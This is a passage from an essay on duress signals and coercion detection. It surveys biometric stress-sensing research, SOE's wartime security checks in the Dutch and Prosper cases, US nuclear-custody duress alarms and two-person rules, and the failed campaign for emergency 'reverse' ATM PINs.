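A later proposal, Srinivasan's *ARMOR*, is weaker against this kind of coercer. It protects stored passwords by putting each one through a secret series of small changes, such as reversing it or rotating its letters, before the server hashes it. A separate registry holds each account's series. *ARMOR* suggests giving a duress password its own series in the registry, but does not evaluate the idea and leaves the alarm's reliability and resistance to misuse to future work. The server would have to store a second hash for the account, which gives up ARMOR's main advantage of leaving the password database unchanged. All of ARMOR's protection also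 depends on keeping the registry secret from the attacker, and a coerced administrator who could open it would see which password raises the alarm.

### Measuring fear

All of these schemes require a frightened person to remember a code and decide to use it. Researchers have also tried to detect coercion from her body, so that she doesn't have to do anything. Matthew and Anderson (2016), in *Developing Coercion Detection Solutions for Biometric Security*, call such methods involuntary and methods such as a duress PIN voluntary.

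Gupta and Gao's system, described in *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance*, relies on skin conducting electricity better when a person is under stress. It builds a cryptographic key from the sound of the user speaking a password and readings from sensors on her fingers. At enrolment, it records her while she is calm and turns the readings into a string of ones and zeros. For each position that stays the same from one reading to the next, the system stores a real piece of the key under the usual value and garbage under the other. If she is frightened at login, enough positions change that the system picks up garbage and produces the wrong key.

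This scheme refuses access instead of sending a signal. Gupta and Gao consider that stronger than a duress code, because the user can't comply even if she wants to. They argue that a coercer who knows this won't threaten her. They concede that one who doesn't know it could put her in danger, but they leave that problem aside. It is a serious problem, since an ordinary duress code is designed to keep the coercer from facing a vault that stays shut. Gupta and Gao also acknowledge that the coercer could accuse her of deliberately mispronouncing the password.

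The researchers recruited 43 students aged 18 to 30. Four pulled off the sensors when they became nervous, leaving 39. In the first experiment, participants looked at pleasant pictures and then watched a horror film, while the researchers played a fake heartbeat that sped up. In the second, participants typed sentences after a warning that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer and lose all the data. The computer restarted after three minutes whatever they did, and a researcher came in and accused them of pressing the key. Some apologised repeatedly and some confessed.

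The horror film gave worse results, probably because it didn't frighten everyone. In the second experiment, which used skin conductance alone, the system at one of its better settings accepted 3.2% of attempts by stressed users and refused 2.2% of attempts by calm ones. These figures are probably optimistic, because Gupta and Gao tried many settings on the same data, and the calm readings used to test the system came from the same sitting as those used to train it. They didn't ask anyone to come back another day, and they expected more refusals from people who were happy, sad or angry.

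Even a 2.2% error rate is high for a login system. In an office of 200 people who each log in twice a day, it would turn away about nine calm people every day. Someone would have to let them in by another route, which a coercer could also use.

One such route is a colleague who vouches for the person locked out. Gupta, Ding and Gao (2012), in *Coercion Resistance in Authentication Responsibility Shifting*, tested whether the colleague's skin would also reveal coercion when the secret belongs to someone else. They gave 29 students the password to a researcher's laptop. A second researcher, who had been caught snooping on it, then came in, demanded the password and threatened to complain to his professor. Four students gave it up, and 86% said they had felt nervous and stressed. With the best-reported setting, the system accepted 3.1% of readings taken under pressure and refused 1.7% of calm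 ones. (Gupta and colleagues call the first figure the false-alarm rate, although it measures missed coercion.) The skin readings of all four who gave in showed stress. These results are encouraging, but the threat was much milder than an armed robber's, and the calm readings again came from the same session.

Matthew and Anderson question stress as a sign of coercion because it is common in modern workplaces, and exercise, tension and heavy workloads produce similar readings. They also consider detecting coercion from the surroundings, for instance by flagging two people close together at a scanner, but two colleagues carrying a heavy parcel would be flagged too. They reject most methods of this kind because of the false readings.

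The stress objection seems to me decisive against using skin conductance alone to lock people out. None of these experiments tested the two most important cases, an uncoerced person who is in a bad mood or a hurry, and a coerced person who has had weeks to get used to the coercion. If a state has been threatening an operator's relatives for months, she may be no more anxious at login than she was at enrolment.

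*Chill-Pass* (Wolotsky, Husain and Choe, 2016) tried to get round the problem by measuring pleasure as well. Some music gives listeners "chills", and the response differs from person to person. A user enrols by choosing pieces that affect her strongly. The pieces have no lyrics, because songs with words tend to bring back memories that change her response from day to day. To log in, she listens to a one-minute extract while a headset records her brain waves and a watch records her heart rate. A frightened person shouldn't be able to produce the same response. Wolotsky and colleagues add that the record could expose an insider who falsely claims to have been coerced.

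Wolotsky and colleagues tested five students, collected 100 samples and reported an accuracy of over 90%. That figure measures how well the system told the five students apart by their responses to music. They expected coercion to distort those responses, but they based this on earlier research on stress, not on their own test. Five people are also too few to show how often the system would refuse a legitimate user whose response had changed because she was tired of her song.

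### Skills the operator cannot describe

A coercer can't extract a password that the operator doesn't consciously know. *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, first published in 2012, describes a way to teach people one with a computer game like *Guitar Hero*. Circles fall down six columns, and the player presses the matching key as each one reaches the bottom. Most of the circles follow a hidden sequence of 30 key presses, repeated over a session of 30 to 45 minutes. Players get better at that sequence without noticing it. To log in, the user plays for five or six minutes, and the system checks whether she does better on her own sequence than on two unfamiliar ones. There are about 2³⁸ possible sequences, or roughly 250 billion.

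In the first experiment, 35 people hit 79.2% of the circles in their trained sequence and 70.6% in the others. The difference was clear for the group, but a login system has to recognise individuals, and the advantage was statistically reliable for only 25 of the 35. It was reliable for 15 of 32 people after a week and for 49 of 80 after two weeks, though the two-week group took a test twice as long. A system that fails to recognise about four in ten users after two weeks is not reliable enough to control access to an office.

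The secret did seem hard to extract. Participants rated how familiar various sequences looked on a scale from 0 to 10, giving their own an average of 6.5 and the others 5.15. That difference is too small to suggest that they could recite their sequence. A coercer might instead make a victim play every possible run of three keys and see which she played best. When the researchers tried this with 34 people, there was no real difference between their scores on runs from their own sequence (73.9%) and on the rest (73.2%). Runs of four or five keys did reveal some learning in later experiments, but a coercer would have far more of them to test.

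A coercer can still make the operator play the game for him. The design assumes that he questions her somewhere else and then takes the test himself, in front of a guard who checks that he has no electronic help. It doesn't work for remote logins, because he could force her to log in and then take over the session. In *Using procedural memory to thwart "rubber-hose cryptanalysis"*, an online forum discussion of the research, one commenter made the same objection: "Even if you can't divulge the password, you can still enter it". Another replied that the method still has some value, since a kidnapper would have to bring his victim to the login point and couldn't get the password out of her by telephone.

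Commenters on the forum also raised the problem of stress. One imagined a cash machine that paid out except when customers were in a hurry and really needed the money. Another thought that distress passwords were already a simpler and more reliable way to detect coercion. They are certainly simpler, and they leave the decision to raise an alarm with the operator, who may know that it would get her or her family killed, which a sensor cannot detect.

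## Duress words in wartime radio and nuclear custody

During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) sent agents into German-occupied Europe to carry out sabotage and arm resistance groups. The agents kept in touch with London through radio operators, who sent encoded messages in Morse. If the Germans caught an operator with his set and codes, they could make him carry on transmitting, or transmit in his name, and ask London for more weapons and agents. The Germans called this a *Funkspiel*, or radio game.

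SOE's defence was the security check. In the terms used so far, a captured radio operator was the operator, his captors were the coercers, and the London staff who decoded his messages were the verifiers. The officers who ran the agents in each country were the responders, because they decided whether to send the next aircraft.

### One check to give away and one to keep

SOE's checks were deliberate mistakes at agreed places in a message. An operator usually had two. He could reveal the first, the bluff check, if the Germans interrogated him. He was supposed to withhold the second, the true check, and its absence from a message signalled to London that he was a prisoner or that somebody else was sending.

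SOE needed two checks because an interrogator who knows that such checks exist will ask for one. A prisoner with a single check must give it up or claim that he never had one, which nobody would believe. With two, he can confess to something, and his captors can see him use it in the next message. London could then read the combination:

| Bluff check | True check | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
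| Present | Present | The operator is free, or the Germans have both checks |
| Present | Missing | The operator is a prisoner and has given up only the first check |
| Missing | Missing | A stranger is sending, or the operator is a prisoner or has been careless |
| Missing | Present | The operator has probably forgotten the bluff check |

The true check, a signal by omission, is weaker if the captors have the operator's earlier messages and can decode them, because they can search them for a second regular mistake. This was a danger in the Netherlands, where in late summer 1941 the Germans arrested a Dutch agent of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who was carrying a large number of coded messages. A German cryptographer, Sergeant May, used them to work out the MI6 cipher system, and SOE relied on MI6 for its ciphers and communications at the time.

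### The Dutch agents

SOE's first two Dutch agents, the radio operator Huub Lauwers and the saboteur Thijs Taconis, parachuted into the Netherlands on the night of 6 November 1941. The Germans arrested Lauwers on 6 March 1942 and Taconis three days later. Hermann Giskes, who ran the operation for German military intelligence (the Abwehr), persuaded Lauwers to keep transmitting to London.

Lauwers left out his security checks. Accounts of his case say that he omitted both and that both were secrets between him and SOE, which differs slightly from the usual description of one check to give up under interrogation and one to keep secret. Either way, his messages reached London without the sign that their sender was free, and SOE's Dutch section accepted them as genuine. Lauwers went on omitting the checks and then tried a more obvious signal, putting the letters CAU at the start of messages and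 GHT at the end. Nobody in London acted on that either.

Lauwers improvised the signal "caught", as some prisoners of war have improvised signals, and he had to hope that somebody would put the two halves together. An officer who had already decided that Lauwers was free could dismiss six stray letters as garble. The missing checks should have been harder to dismiss, since SOE had invented them for this situation.

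The Germans had Lauwers radio London for more agents and supplies, and London sent both by parachute. Some of the agents who arrived in March and April 1942 stayed free for a few weeks. From the end of May 1942, German reception parties seem to have been waiting at every drop. The Germans then used the new arrivals' radios as well, so several captured operators were soon sending messages without checks. German operators invented resistance groups and reported successful sabotage. When London asked for an agent to come home, the Germans reported that he had met with some disaster.

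Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later said he had worked out what was happening because the Dutch messages contained no mistakes. Agents in other countries encoded their messages in a hurry and in fear of arrest, and they constantly made errors. He concluded that German cryptographers were encoding the Dutch messages at a desk.

Marks described two further tests. In one, a radio operator ended an exchange with the letters HH, for *Heil Hitler*, the usual German sign-off. This would have baffled a British agent, but the person at the other end replied "HH" at once. In the other, Marks sent an agent a message so garbled that a professional cryptographer might have decoded it but an ordinary agent could not, and the agent answered it.

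These tests reverse an ordinary challenge, because the correct reply gives the sender away. They don't depend on the prisoner's courage or memory, or on a check that he may already have surrendered. However, the account of them comes from Marks's own recollections, in which he is the man who saw the truth, so the evidence may have seemed less clear to him at the time than he suggests. He also reported his suspicions in writing to SOE's leaders in January 1943. By his account, a superior told him not to discuss the matter with anyone else.

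At least 42 agents who arrived in the Netherlands after Lauwers's arrest are known by name. Fifteen of them landed in February, April and May 1943, after Marks's report, and the Germans captured all fifteen on arrival.

The drops stopped because of aircraft losses, which the Royal Air Force could count without judging whether any radio message was genuine. It noticed that its aircraft always reached the Netherlands without opposition, that the landing areas were "too bloody perfect", and that German guns fired on the aircraft on their way home. It lost twelve aircraft on return flights in less than a year and suspended SOE flights to the country after May 1943.

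In the autumn of 1943, two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and John Ubbink, escaped from Haaren prison, reached Switzerland and told the Dutch legation what had happened. The legation reported this to the British government. Giskes guessed that the two men would reach London, so he used a radio link the Germans controlled to send a warning, in another agent's name, that they had changed sides. The British gave this message more weight than the men's own account and imprisoned them from their arrival until after the Normandy landings in June 1944.

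Giskes ended the deception himself on 1 April 1944, with a message complaining that SOE was trying to do business in the Netherlands without "your sole agents". It had lasted nearly 25 months from Lauwers's arrest, although London sent no more agents into it after about the first fourteen months. One account gives 54 captured agents, of whom four survived, while others give fifty or "more than fifty". The Germans sent most of the prisoners to the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944 and executed them there.

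The damage outlasted the operation. Some officials of the Dutch government in exile refused to work with SOE after learning its details. British commanders distrusted the Dutch resistance and ordered the 1st British Airborne Division not to cooperate with it at Arnhem in September 1944, although the resistance could have supplied intelligence and communications.

### London's reply to Gilbert Norman

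Gilbert Norman was the radio operator and second in command of Prosper, SOE's most important network in France. He was known for reliable and accurate work. The Germans captured him in Paris on the night of 23 June 1943 while he and a courier, Andrée Borrel, were encoding messages, and they took his radio and codes. Josef Kieffer, head of counter-intelligence in Paris for the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, had his prisoners brought to 84 Avenue Foch. There he greeted them by their code names and showed them a chart of SOE's organisation to convince them that he already knew everything.

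On 29 June, Norman pretended to cooperate with the Germans and helped them send a message to London, but he left out the true check. SOE replied by reprimanding him for forgetting it and telling him to do better next time.

In Clark and Hengartner's terms, SOE got the hidden reaction and the visible response the wrong way round. It took no hidden action, because it kept treating Norman as free, and it sent a changed answer to a radio the Germans were listening to. Kieffer's men learned from this that a second check existed and that their prisoner had kept it from them.

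Josef Goetz, the SD's radio expert, said after the war that the reply had pushed Norman "over the margin of doubt and into practical co-operation". M. R. D. Foot, SOE's official historian, thought one of the captured leaders had broken down and that the evidence pointed to Norman. Several SOE agents later described him helping the Germans, and Andrée Borrel's brother-in-law said Norman came to his home with three Germans, who took his radio and sent him to Buchenwald.

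Other parts of the story are less certain. Norman did not survive to defend himself, and much of the case against him comes from German officers who had reasons to present their prisoners as willing helpers. Kieffer and Norman allegedly agreed that the Germans would spare captured agents if Norman identified the network's members and arms dumps. Some agents heard from Norman that Francis Suttill, the head of the network, had approved this pact, but there is little other evidence that Suttill knew of it. If there was a pact, the Germans broke it, and they executed Norman at Mauthausen in September 1944.

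London's reply also can't explain everything that happened to the network. The Germans captured Suttill the morning after Norman's arrest, five days before the message, possibly by following him. But Goetz's claim fits what Norman could see. He had taken a risk to warn London, and London had told his captors about it. A prisoner in that position learns that London will not understand further resistance, and Kieffer was already suggesting that SOE had a high-level traitor.

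By mid-July, SOE's staff in London knew that the Germans had Suttill and Borrel, but they thought Norman was free because messages kept arriving in his name. On 23 July, Nicolas Bodington, a senior officer, and Jack Agazarian, a radio operator, flew to France to find out what had happened. The Germans used Norman's radio and forged notes to invite them to a flat in Paris. Bodington was suspicious and stayed away. Agazarian went, though accounts differ on whether Bodington sent him. The Germans arrested Agazarian there and later executed him.

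### Why a missing check was so easy to excuse

In both cases, the operator decided to signal and the signal reached London. London did not recognise Norman's signal as a sign of distress. In the Dutch case, recognition and response both failed, since Marks says he recognised the signal but could not get anyone to act on it.

The checks were unreliable partly because they were deliberate mistakes, which were hard to tell from the many accidental ones in these messages. Frightened agents made errors when encoding by hand, and clerks receiving a weak signal could lose or mishear letters. Poor reception could therefore erase a check that a free agent had sent correctly, or create something resembling one that a prisoner had left out. Free agents also forgot their checks, so clerks could easily explain away a missing one.

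That excuse becomes much weaker when the check is missing repeatedly. Suppose free operators left out the true check in one message in five, a very careless rate. One missing check would then be weak evidence of coercion, but five in a row from the same operator would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵), if each lapse were independent. The lapses might not be independent, because an operator who had misunderstood his instructions would leave the check out every time. London could have tested that explanation by reading his earlier messages. Norman had been transmitting from France for months and was known for accuracy, so one omission from him deserved more attention than one from a careless colleague.

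The failure also depended on who received the signal. SOE's Dutch section had chosen the agents, planned the drops and reported the results. If its officers accepted that Lauwers was a prisoner, they also had to accept that their network did not exist and that they had sent people to their deaths. SOE was also competing with MI6, from which it had partly been formed, and a disaster in the Netherlands would have helped its rival. Historians generally attribute the failure to denial and rivalry. Some Dutch writers have suspected a traitor in London, or a deliberate sacrifice to hide Allied invasion plans. Foot's more widely accepted judgement was "sound police work on the German side, assisted by Anglo-Dutch incompetence in London".

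Marks was better placed to judge the messages than the Dutch section, because he had no network to defend and could compare Dutch traffic with that of every other country, but he had no power to stop a flight. An organisation that wants its duress signals believed could give that power to someone in his position, so that people whose work depends on an operator being free don't also decide whether the operator has been captured.

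### Duress alarms at nuclear sites

American rules on the custody of nuclear material deal with some of the same problems, and many are public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian companies that hold such material, and its rules cover only the civilian part of the system. The Energy Department has its own orders for its weapons sites, and the armed forces have theirs.

The most demanding rules cover plants that hold uranium or plutonium that a thief could use in a bomb. They appear in *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Staffed entry points in the outer barrier, patrols, guard stations and both of the site's alarm stations "shall be provided with duress alarms". The rule does not define a duress alarm or prescribe how a guard sets one off. It requires emergency exits to have an alarm that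 people can see and hear on the spot but does not require this of duress alarms, so a site may make them silent at the guard's post.

Every alarm must register in two separate alarm stations, both staffed at all times, so that "a single act cannot remove the capability of calling for assistance". A gate guard held at gunpoint can therefore alert both stations at once, and if intruders take over one station, the person inside it can warn the other. The rule also forbids giving one member of the security staff control of two parts of a system that back each other up, if that could defeat the system.

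The site has to test its duress alarms at the start of every security shift. With three shifts a day, that is about 1,100 tests a year, far more than a bank customer's emergency PIN is likely to get. This partly answers Callas's objection that people fail with a code they have never rehearsed, though that depends on whether the guards do the testing themselves. The tests also check the equipment without giving guards practice at deciding to use it under threat. A real alarm at the change of shift might also be mistaken for a test.

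The responders are closer than for an ordinary burglar alarm because they are already on the premises. They include a tactical team of at least five people and a further force of armed guards. When they have evidence of an intrusion, they must determine whether there is a threat, assess it, put themselves between the intruders and the material, and call the police. Each shift must practise at least every four months, and a third of the exercises must be mock attacks. A guard who presses the alarm, unlike Lauwers, has good reason to expect help.

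The NRC's section on protecting nuclear power reactors does not mention duress alarms. It requires the person who controls entry to the site to sit inside a bullet-resisting structure, so that he can respond or summon help, and it requires guards to keep in continuous contact with the alarm stations. A reactor's own security plan may well include duress alarms, but operators must protect those plans from disclosure.

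### Codes and call-in times on the road

The clearest public requirement for a duress code in American nuclear regulation applies to shipments of spent reactor fuel. A lorry carrying the fuel has no alarm station nearby, and its armed escorts report by radio or telephone to a movement control centre that must be staffed for the whole journey. The eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of irradiated reactor fuel in transit* requires the shipper's written procedures to include "a strategy for the use of authentication and duress codes".

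An authentication code shows only who is calling, so the escorts also need a duress code to signal that they are being coerced. SOE used the same missing check to reveal both impostors and captured agents, so even an officer who took a missing check seriously could not tell which he was dealing with. Police responding to a convoy need to know the difference because it tells them whether there may be a live hostage in the cab.

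The escorts have to call in at random intervals of no more than two hours while the vehicle is moving, and at least every 30 minutes when it has stopped. Shipment guidance in a workshop binder from MRMTC, a committee of Midwestern states on transporting radioactive material, allows the person at the control centre to do other work as long as they can still answer incoming messages promptly. This guards against a common failure, in which nobody is paying attention when a signal arrives.

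The rules for moving weapons-usable material are stricter. Under the eCFR's *Transportation physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures*, a road or rail shipment has seven armed escorts, who must call the control centre at least every half hour. If they miss a call, the shipper must immediately notify the police and the NRC and start its emergency plan. During transfers between vehicles, two of the seven guards watch from a separate position, perhaps in a radio car, and their commander calls them at least every 30 minutes. If he misses a call, the two guards ask the police for help.

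A missed call, like a missing true check in an SOE message, is a signal by omission. But here the rule specifies in advance what the omission means, so nobody at the control centre has to decide whether the escorts have probably forgotten. A flat battery or a valley with no reception can therefore send the police out when nothing is wrong. Regulators evidently accept such false alarms for material that could make a bomb.

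The call-in also limits how long a silent attack can go unnoticed. If calls are half an hour apart and attackers disable the convoy at a random moment, the next call is due 15 minutes later on average and 30 at most. With calls up to two hours apart, a lorry at 50 miles an hour could be 100 miles away before the centre noticed a missed call. The rule for spent fuel therefore also requires continuous electronic tracking of the vehicle.

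But a missed call only reveals an attack that stops the escorts calling. An intelligent coercer will make them call on time and report that all is well, as the Germans did with their Dutch prisoners, and the calls will then falsely reassure the control centre every half hour. Unless an escort can put a duress code into the call, the schedule protects against ambush and radio failure but does not help a hostage. With a code, he can signal during any compulsory call, and the coercer can't prevent this by keeping him off the radio, because a missed call also brings the police.

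### The second person

Two-person rules add a check that works without any code. At plants that hold weapons-usable material, at least two people must be present in any area where it is stored or processed. At reactors, the rule applies to vital areas, such as the control room, when there is a credible threat to the site. The two people there must stay within sight of each other.

The armed forces apply the same idea to weapons. A 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction on the "Two-Person Concept" described "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people had to be present during any task. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has since replaced that instruction. Another Air Force publication requires two authorised people at any operation with a nuclear weapon, and both must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step.

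That last requirement matters for coercion. If a gang holds a technician's family and tells him to remove a component, his partner should see that the step is wrong and stop him, whether or not he signals. Unlike the London clerks, the partner is standing beside him and knows the work. The rule is much weaker when the forced act looks normal, such as opening a door at the usual hour so that someone else can follow. Then the partner needs a word or gesture to tell him that his colleague is under threat.

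The alarm stations at reactors show how the two measures could work together. An operator in one station cannot switch off a detector or a lock at certain doors without the "knowledge and concurrence" of the operator in the other. An intruder who threatens the first operator therefore needs the second to agree, and the second probably will if he hears a routine request in a familiar voice and has no reason to doubt it. A duress word in that request would let the first operator comply while giving the second a reason to refuse and call for help. The public rule requires the agreement but includes no method for detecting that one operator is acting under threat.

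A coercer can also take both people, in which case either can signal, and the odds improve somewhat. If each had an even chance of getting a duress word out unnoticed, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed 75% of the time. The chances are unlikely to be independent, since the same gunman is watching both and each may fear what he will do to the other. The convoy rule avoids part of this problem by keeping two guards far enough from the rest that one act should not capture everybody.

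### What the rules keep secret

The public rules specify who must have duress alarms and codes in civilian nuclear custody and how often sites must test them. They do not include the duress words, how often guards change them, or how the control centre replies to one. That reply would show whether the industry has avoided SOE's mistake with Norman.

Much of this is Safeguards Information, which is unclassified but legally protected from disclosure. For spent-fuel shipments it covers the security plan, communications and their limitations, and the procedures for responding to an attack. Attackers who knew where a convoy normally lost its radio signal could stop it there, and the control centre might attribute the silence to the terrain. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) mentions extra patrols among the measures that reactor owners adopted under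 earlier security orders, but withholds the specifics. Any duress words that military crews and guards use are also secret.

This secrecy protects the codes but also prevents outsiders from checking how well they work. No public record shows how often nuclear guards have sent a duress signal or how often a control centre has missed one.

The public part may also shrink, because in June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to replace many detailed instructions on physical security with general objectives that each site could meet in its own way. The summary of main changes in its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) does not mention duress alarms or duress codes, and the detailed rules on both were still in force in early July. However, a requirement that every patrol have a duress alarm is the kind of specific instruction the proposal aims to reduce. A site could keep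 its alarms under a more general rule, but the public would have less assurance that it had.

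## Emergency PINs at cash machines, false alarms and police response

Guards at American plants that hold weapons-usable material have an armed response team on site and duress alarms that are tested every shift. A customer forced by a robber to use a cash machine has no practice and no guard nearby. Entering her PIN backwards will not secretly call the police, though many people believe it will. Banks and manufacturers know of no cash machine that has ever had this feature, but inventors and politicians promoted it for more than twenty years.

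### The campaign for a reverse PIN

Mario Biaggi, a congressman and former police officer, proposed a duress code for cash machines in July 1986. The next year he introduced a measure to have the FBI evaluate the idea, but it never got out of committee. Much of this history comes from *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010), which staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote because Congress had ordered a study of emergency PINs and panic buttons.

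Joseph Zingher, a Chicago businessman, had the idea for an emergency PIN in 1994, according to the fact-checking site Snopes, and patented it in March 1998. His system, SafetyPIN, would treat a reversed or otherwise altered PIN as a distress signal. The machine would pay out as usual, and an alarm company would receive the customer's name and location and a detail such as her driving licence. The police could then recognise her if the robber had taken her somewhere else, and would be less likely to mistake her for the robber. Zingher never had a customer for SafetyPIN, though he tried to sell it to banks in Illinois, Georgia and Florida and offered banks in Kansas a free trial, which they declined.

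A rival product, ATMOnGuard, asked customers to type one more digit after their normal PIN to show whether the withdrawal was voluntary or forced. This is easier than reversing a number. The product's seller was still trying to arrange trials with banks in 2010.

Legislators were more receptive than banks. A bill in Illinois would have required every cash machine in the state to accept a reversed PIN as an alarm, but lawmakers weakened it before passing it. Under the act that took effect in January 2004, a machine "may be designed and programmed" this way, though banks probably didn't need that permission. A second act, in force from August 2004, made clear that no operator has to do it. Senator Jacqueline Collins tried to change "may" to "must" with the Illinois General Assembly's *SB1355* (2009) but failed, and the Illinois General Assembly's *205 ILCS 616/50* still had the optional wording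 in 2026. A rule also published by the Illinois General Assembly requires operators that choose the feature to tell customers and the local police about it every year.

A similar mandate died in a Kansas senate committee in 2004. The Georgia bill followed the death of Kimberly Boyd in September 2005. As Snopes recounts, a convicted sex offender carjacked her and forced her to withdraw cash. She died when he crashed her car while a civilian was following them. Her husband, Michael Boyd, asked the state to require panic codes, but the bill did not pass. An alert from the cash machine might have told the police where she was, but nobody can know whether it would have saved her, since the crash happened during a pursuit.

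In September 2006, people began forwarding a tip that cash machines already accepted emergency PINs, and that victims seldom used them only because they hadn't heard of them. One version claimed that staff at the Bank of Nova Scotia had confirmed this. Another said the banknotes would stick halfway out of the machine while the police were on their way. A spokeswoman for Diebold Nixdorf, a large manufacturer of cash machines, told the fact-checkers at VERIFY that the legend probably grew out of the old legislation, and the dates are consistent with that.

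The rumour that entering a PIN backwards alerts the police could hurt someone who believes it. Cash machines treat a reversed PIN as a wrong PIN, so a customer who tries it gets an error message while the robber watches.

### PINs that read the same backwards

Of the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, 100 read the same backwards, such as 2222 and 4334. People don't choose PINs at random, so the share in real use could be higher than 1%. If a system simply treated a reversed PIN as an alarm, customers with these PINs either could not send one or would send one with every withdrawal.

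Zingher had a separate rule for each type of PIN that reads the same backwards. If all four digits are the same, the customer adds one to each, so 2222 becomes 3333. If the PIN is like 4334, she swaps the inner and outer digits and enters 3443.

The inside-out rule works in both directions, as does swapping the last two digits, so a robber who learns both numbers can't tell which is real. The plus-one rule reveals the real PIN, but it affects only ten PINs, and the bank could refuse to issue them.

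### What the Federal Trade Commission found

Congress had asked for an estimate of the crimes that emergency technology could prevent, its cost, and a comparison of at least three systems. FTC staff concluded that nobody had the data to do any of this. No cash machine had ever had an emergency PIN, so there were no results to measure. The staff sent questionnaires to five major banks and received replies from three, the first, second and fourth largest in the country by assets. Diebold and both sellers of emergency PINs also knew of no installation.

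Crime records gave little indication of how often an emergency PIN could help. The FBI's figures on bank crime left out robberies of customers at cash machines because these are not a federal offence. The Los Angeles police report form had a box for such robberies, but it did not show whether the robber had forced the withdrawal or had waited until the customer had the money, when an emergency PIN is useless. Some academic research indicated that most of these robberies happen after the withdrawal.

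The cost estimates ran from $25 to thousands of dollars per machine, partly because they covered different things:

| Source of the estimate | Cost | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Zingher | About $25 per machine, or $10 million for the country's 400,000 | Changing the PIN-checking software on the computers that run the networks; no royalties or maintenance |
| Diebold | Probably thousands of dollars per machine | Changing the software on the hardware that verifies PINs |
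| Illinois banking regulator | $1,500 to thousands of dollars per machine, and at least $7.5 million for the machines it regulated | Physical changes to the cash machines, without the programming |

Zingher said the machines themselves would not need to be altered, and Diebold agreed. His cost estimate relied on an alarm connection that he said already existed for the employees who load the cash, a claim FTC staff could not check. It is also unclear whether his estimate included the cost of linking the networks. Customers of one bank often use another bank's machines, and Wells Fargo thought that making the alarm work everywhere would require coordinating thousands of organisations. ACI Worldwide, which supplies payment software, started a proper cost study for Illinois but dropped it when the mandate fell through.

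The staff concluded that the benefits might not exceed the costs, but warned that their evidence was too anecdotal for a definite answer. The report did not prove the reverse PIN unworkable, though critics often cite it as if it had.

### Whether fumbling would endanger the customer

The banks' main objection was that a frightened customer would make mistakes. Bank of America pointed out that some of its customers had PINs of up to twelve digits. Wells Fargo worried that a customer might stall, hoping the police would come, and make the robber angrier. Diebold had discussed emergency PINs with many banks and said that none was interested, for the same reason. A spokeswoman for the American Bankers Association added, in HeraldNet's *Alas, a panic code for ATMs currently isn’t plausible*, that the feature could give customers a false sense of security. She advised customers to hand over the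 money, get away and then call the police.

FTC staff found no evidence confirming the risk of fumbling, and no evidence or analysis disputing it. The banks had a reason to stress the danger because they would have had to pay for the system, while Zingher had a reason to play it down. Neither side had tested it, although a laboratory study could at least have measured how many people can quickly reverse their PIN under stress.

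Even without that experiment, the objection is plausible for a reversed PIN, because most people remember their PIN by finger movement and would have to work out the reverse. It is weaker for a single extra digit. Supporters can also answer that the feature is optional, so a customer who doubts her memory can enter her normal PIN. But the option could still endanger her if she mistypes it. Today a robber who sees a wrong PIN will probably put it down to nerves, but if every machine had an emergency PIN, he might suspect a signal and punish her.

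The Illinois regulator made a poor argument against emergency PINs when it said that resisting a robber over a withdrawal limit of about $200 was not prudent, because the code pays out the money as usual. Express kidnapping was always the stronger case for an emergency PIN. The alarm then protects the victim's life more than her money, and if the kidnapper drives her from one machine to the next, a signal at each stop would give the police a trail to follow. The FTC's staff accepted that such criminals could not just wait until after the withdrawal, but a kidnapper could still demand both PINs and choose between them at random, as Clark and Hengartner had described.

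### No deployment since 2010

The industry's answer did not change after the report. Clarke (2022) reports in *Entering ATM PIN Number Backward Does NOT Alert Police To ATM Crime* that a director of the ATM Industry Association confirmed that neither his organisation nor a sister body for cash-machine security knew of any emergency PIN system in use "in the U.S. or anywhere else in the world". Diebold Nixdorf said the same of its own machines and other manufacturers'.

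ASB (2014), a New Zealand bank, reported that no major bank in the country had reverse-PIN software on its machines. Geo News' *Contrary to claims, entering ATM PIN backward won’t alert police* reports that three commercial banks and two senior police officials in Pakistan rejected the claim that a reversed PIN alerts police. Factly's *Entering ATM PIN in reverse order will not notify the Police* rejects the same claim for India. A small bank could have added a duress PIN without telling the trade association, but customers could not use it unless they knew about it.

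### The panic buttons in Oakland

Banks have tried panic buttons on cash machines in only a few places. In the early 1990s, the police in Oakland, California, asked Wells Fargo to put emergency buttons on several of its machines. The trial lasted less than six months and produced 500 alarms, all of them false, and the police asked the bank to remove the buttons.

Wells Fargo did not explain what caused the alarms. FTC staff suggested accidents, pranks and nervous customers. Sharon Hill, a small borough in Pennsylvania, had similar trouble with the button on its only outdoor machine. Most people who pressed it thought it would call a bank employee to help them with the machine.

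The trial still allows a rough estimate of how many alarms from such a system could be genuine. If each alarm independently has the same chance p of being genuine, the probability of seeing none in 500 is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The upper limit on the genuine share, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 0.6%, or 1 alarm in 167.

That calculation assumes that the alarms were independent and that police classified each one correctly. One prankster could have pressed a button twenty times, and if the 500 alarms came from 100 separate causes, the upper limit rises to about 3%. A robber and his victim could also have left before an officer arrived, and the officer would have recorded a false alarm. The figure of 500 is probably rounded, but this has little effect on the result.

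The result also does not carry over directly to PINs. Anyone walking past could press a button, while a reversed PIN requires a card and the right four digits. SafeAlert Systems, which made the buttons, later changed them to work only after a customer had inserted a card, and claimed that this greatly reduced false alarms. The company advises customers to press the button only after the robber has gone, so as not to provoke him, which means they are reporting a crime rather than signalling duress.

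### How many alarms would be real

Few alarms can be real when coercion is much rarer than error. Let c be the share of transactions that happen under coercion, u the chance that a coerced customer sends the signal, and e the chance that a free customer sends it by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is

real share = cu ÷ (cu + (1 − c)e)

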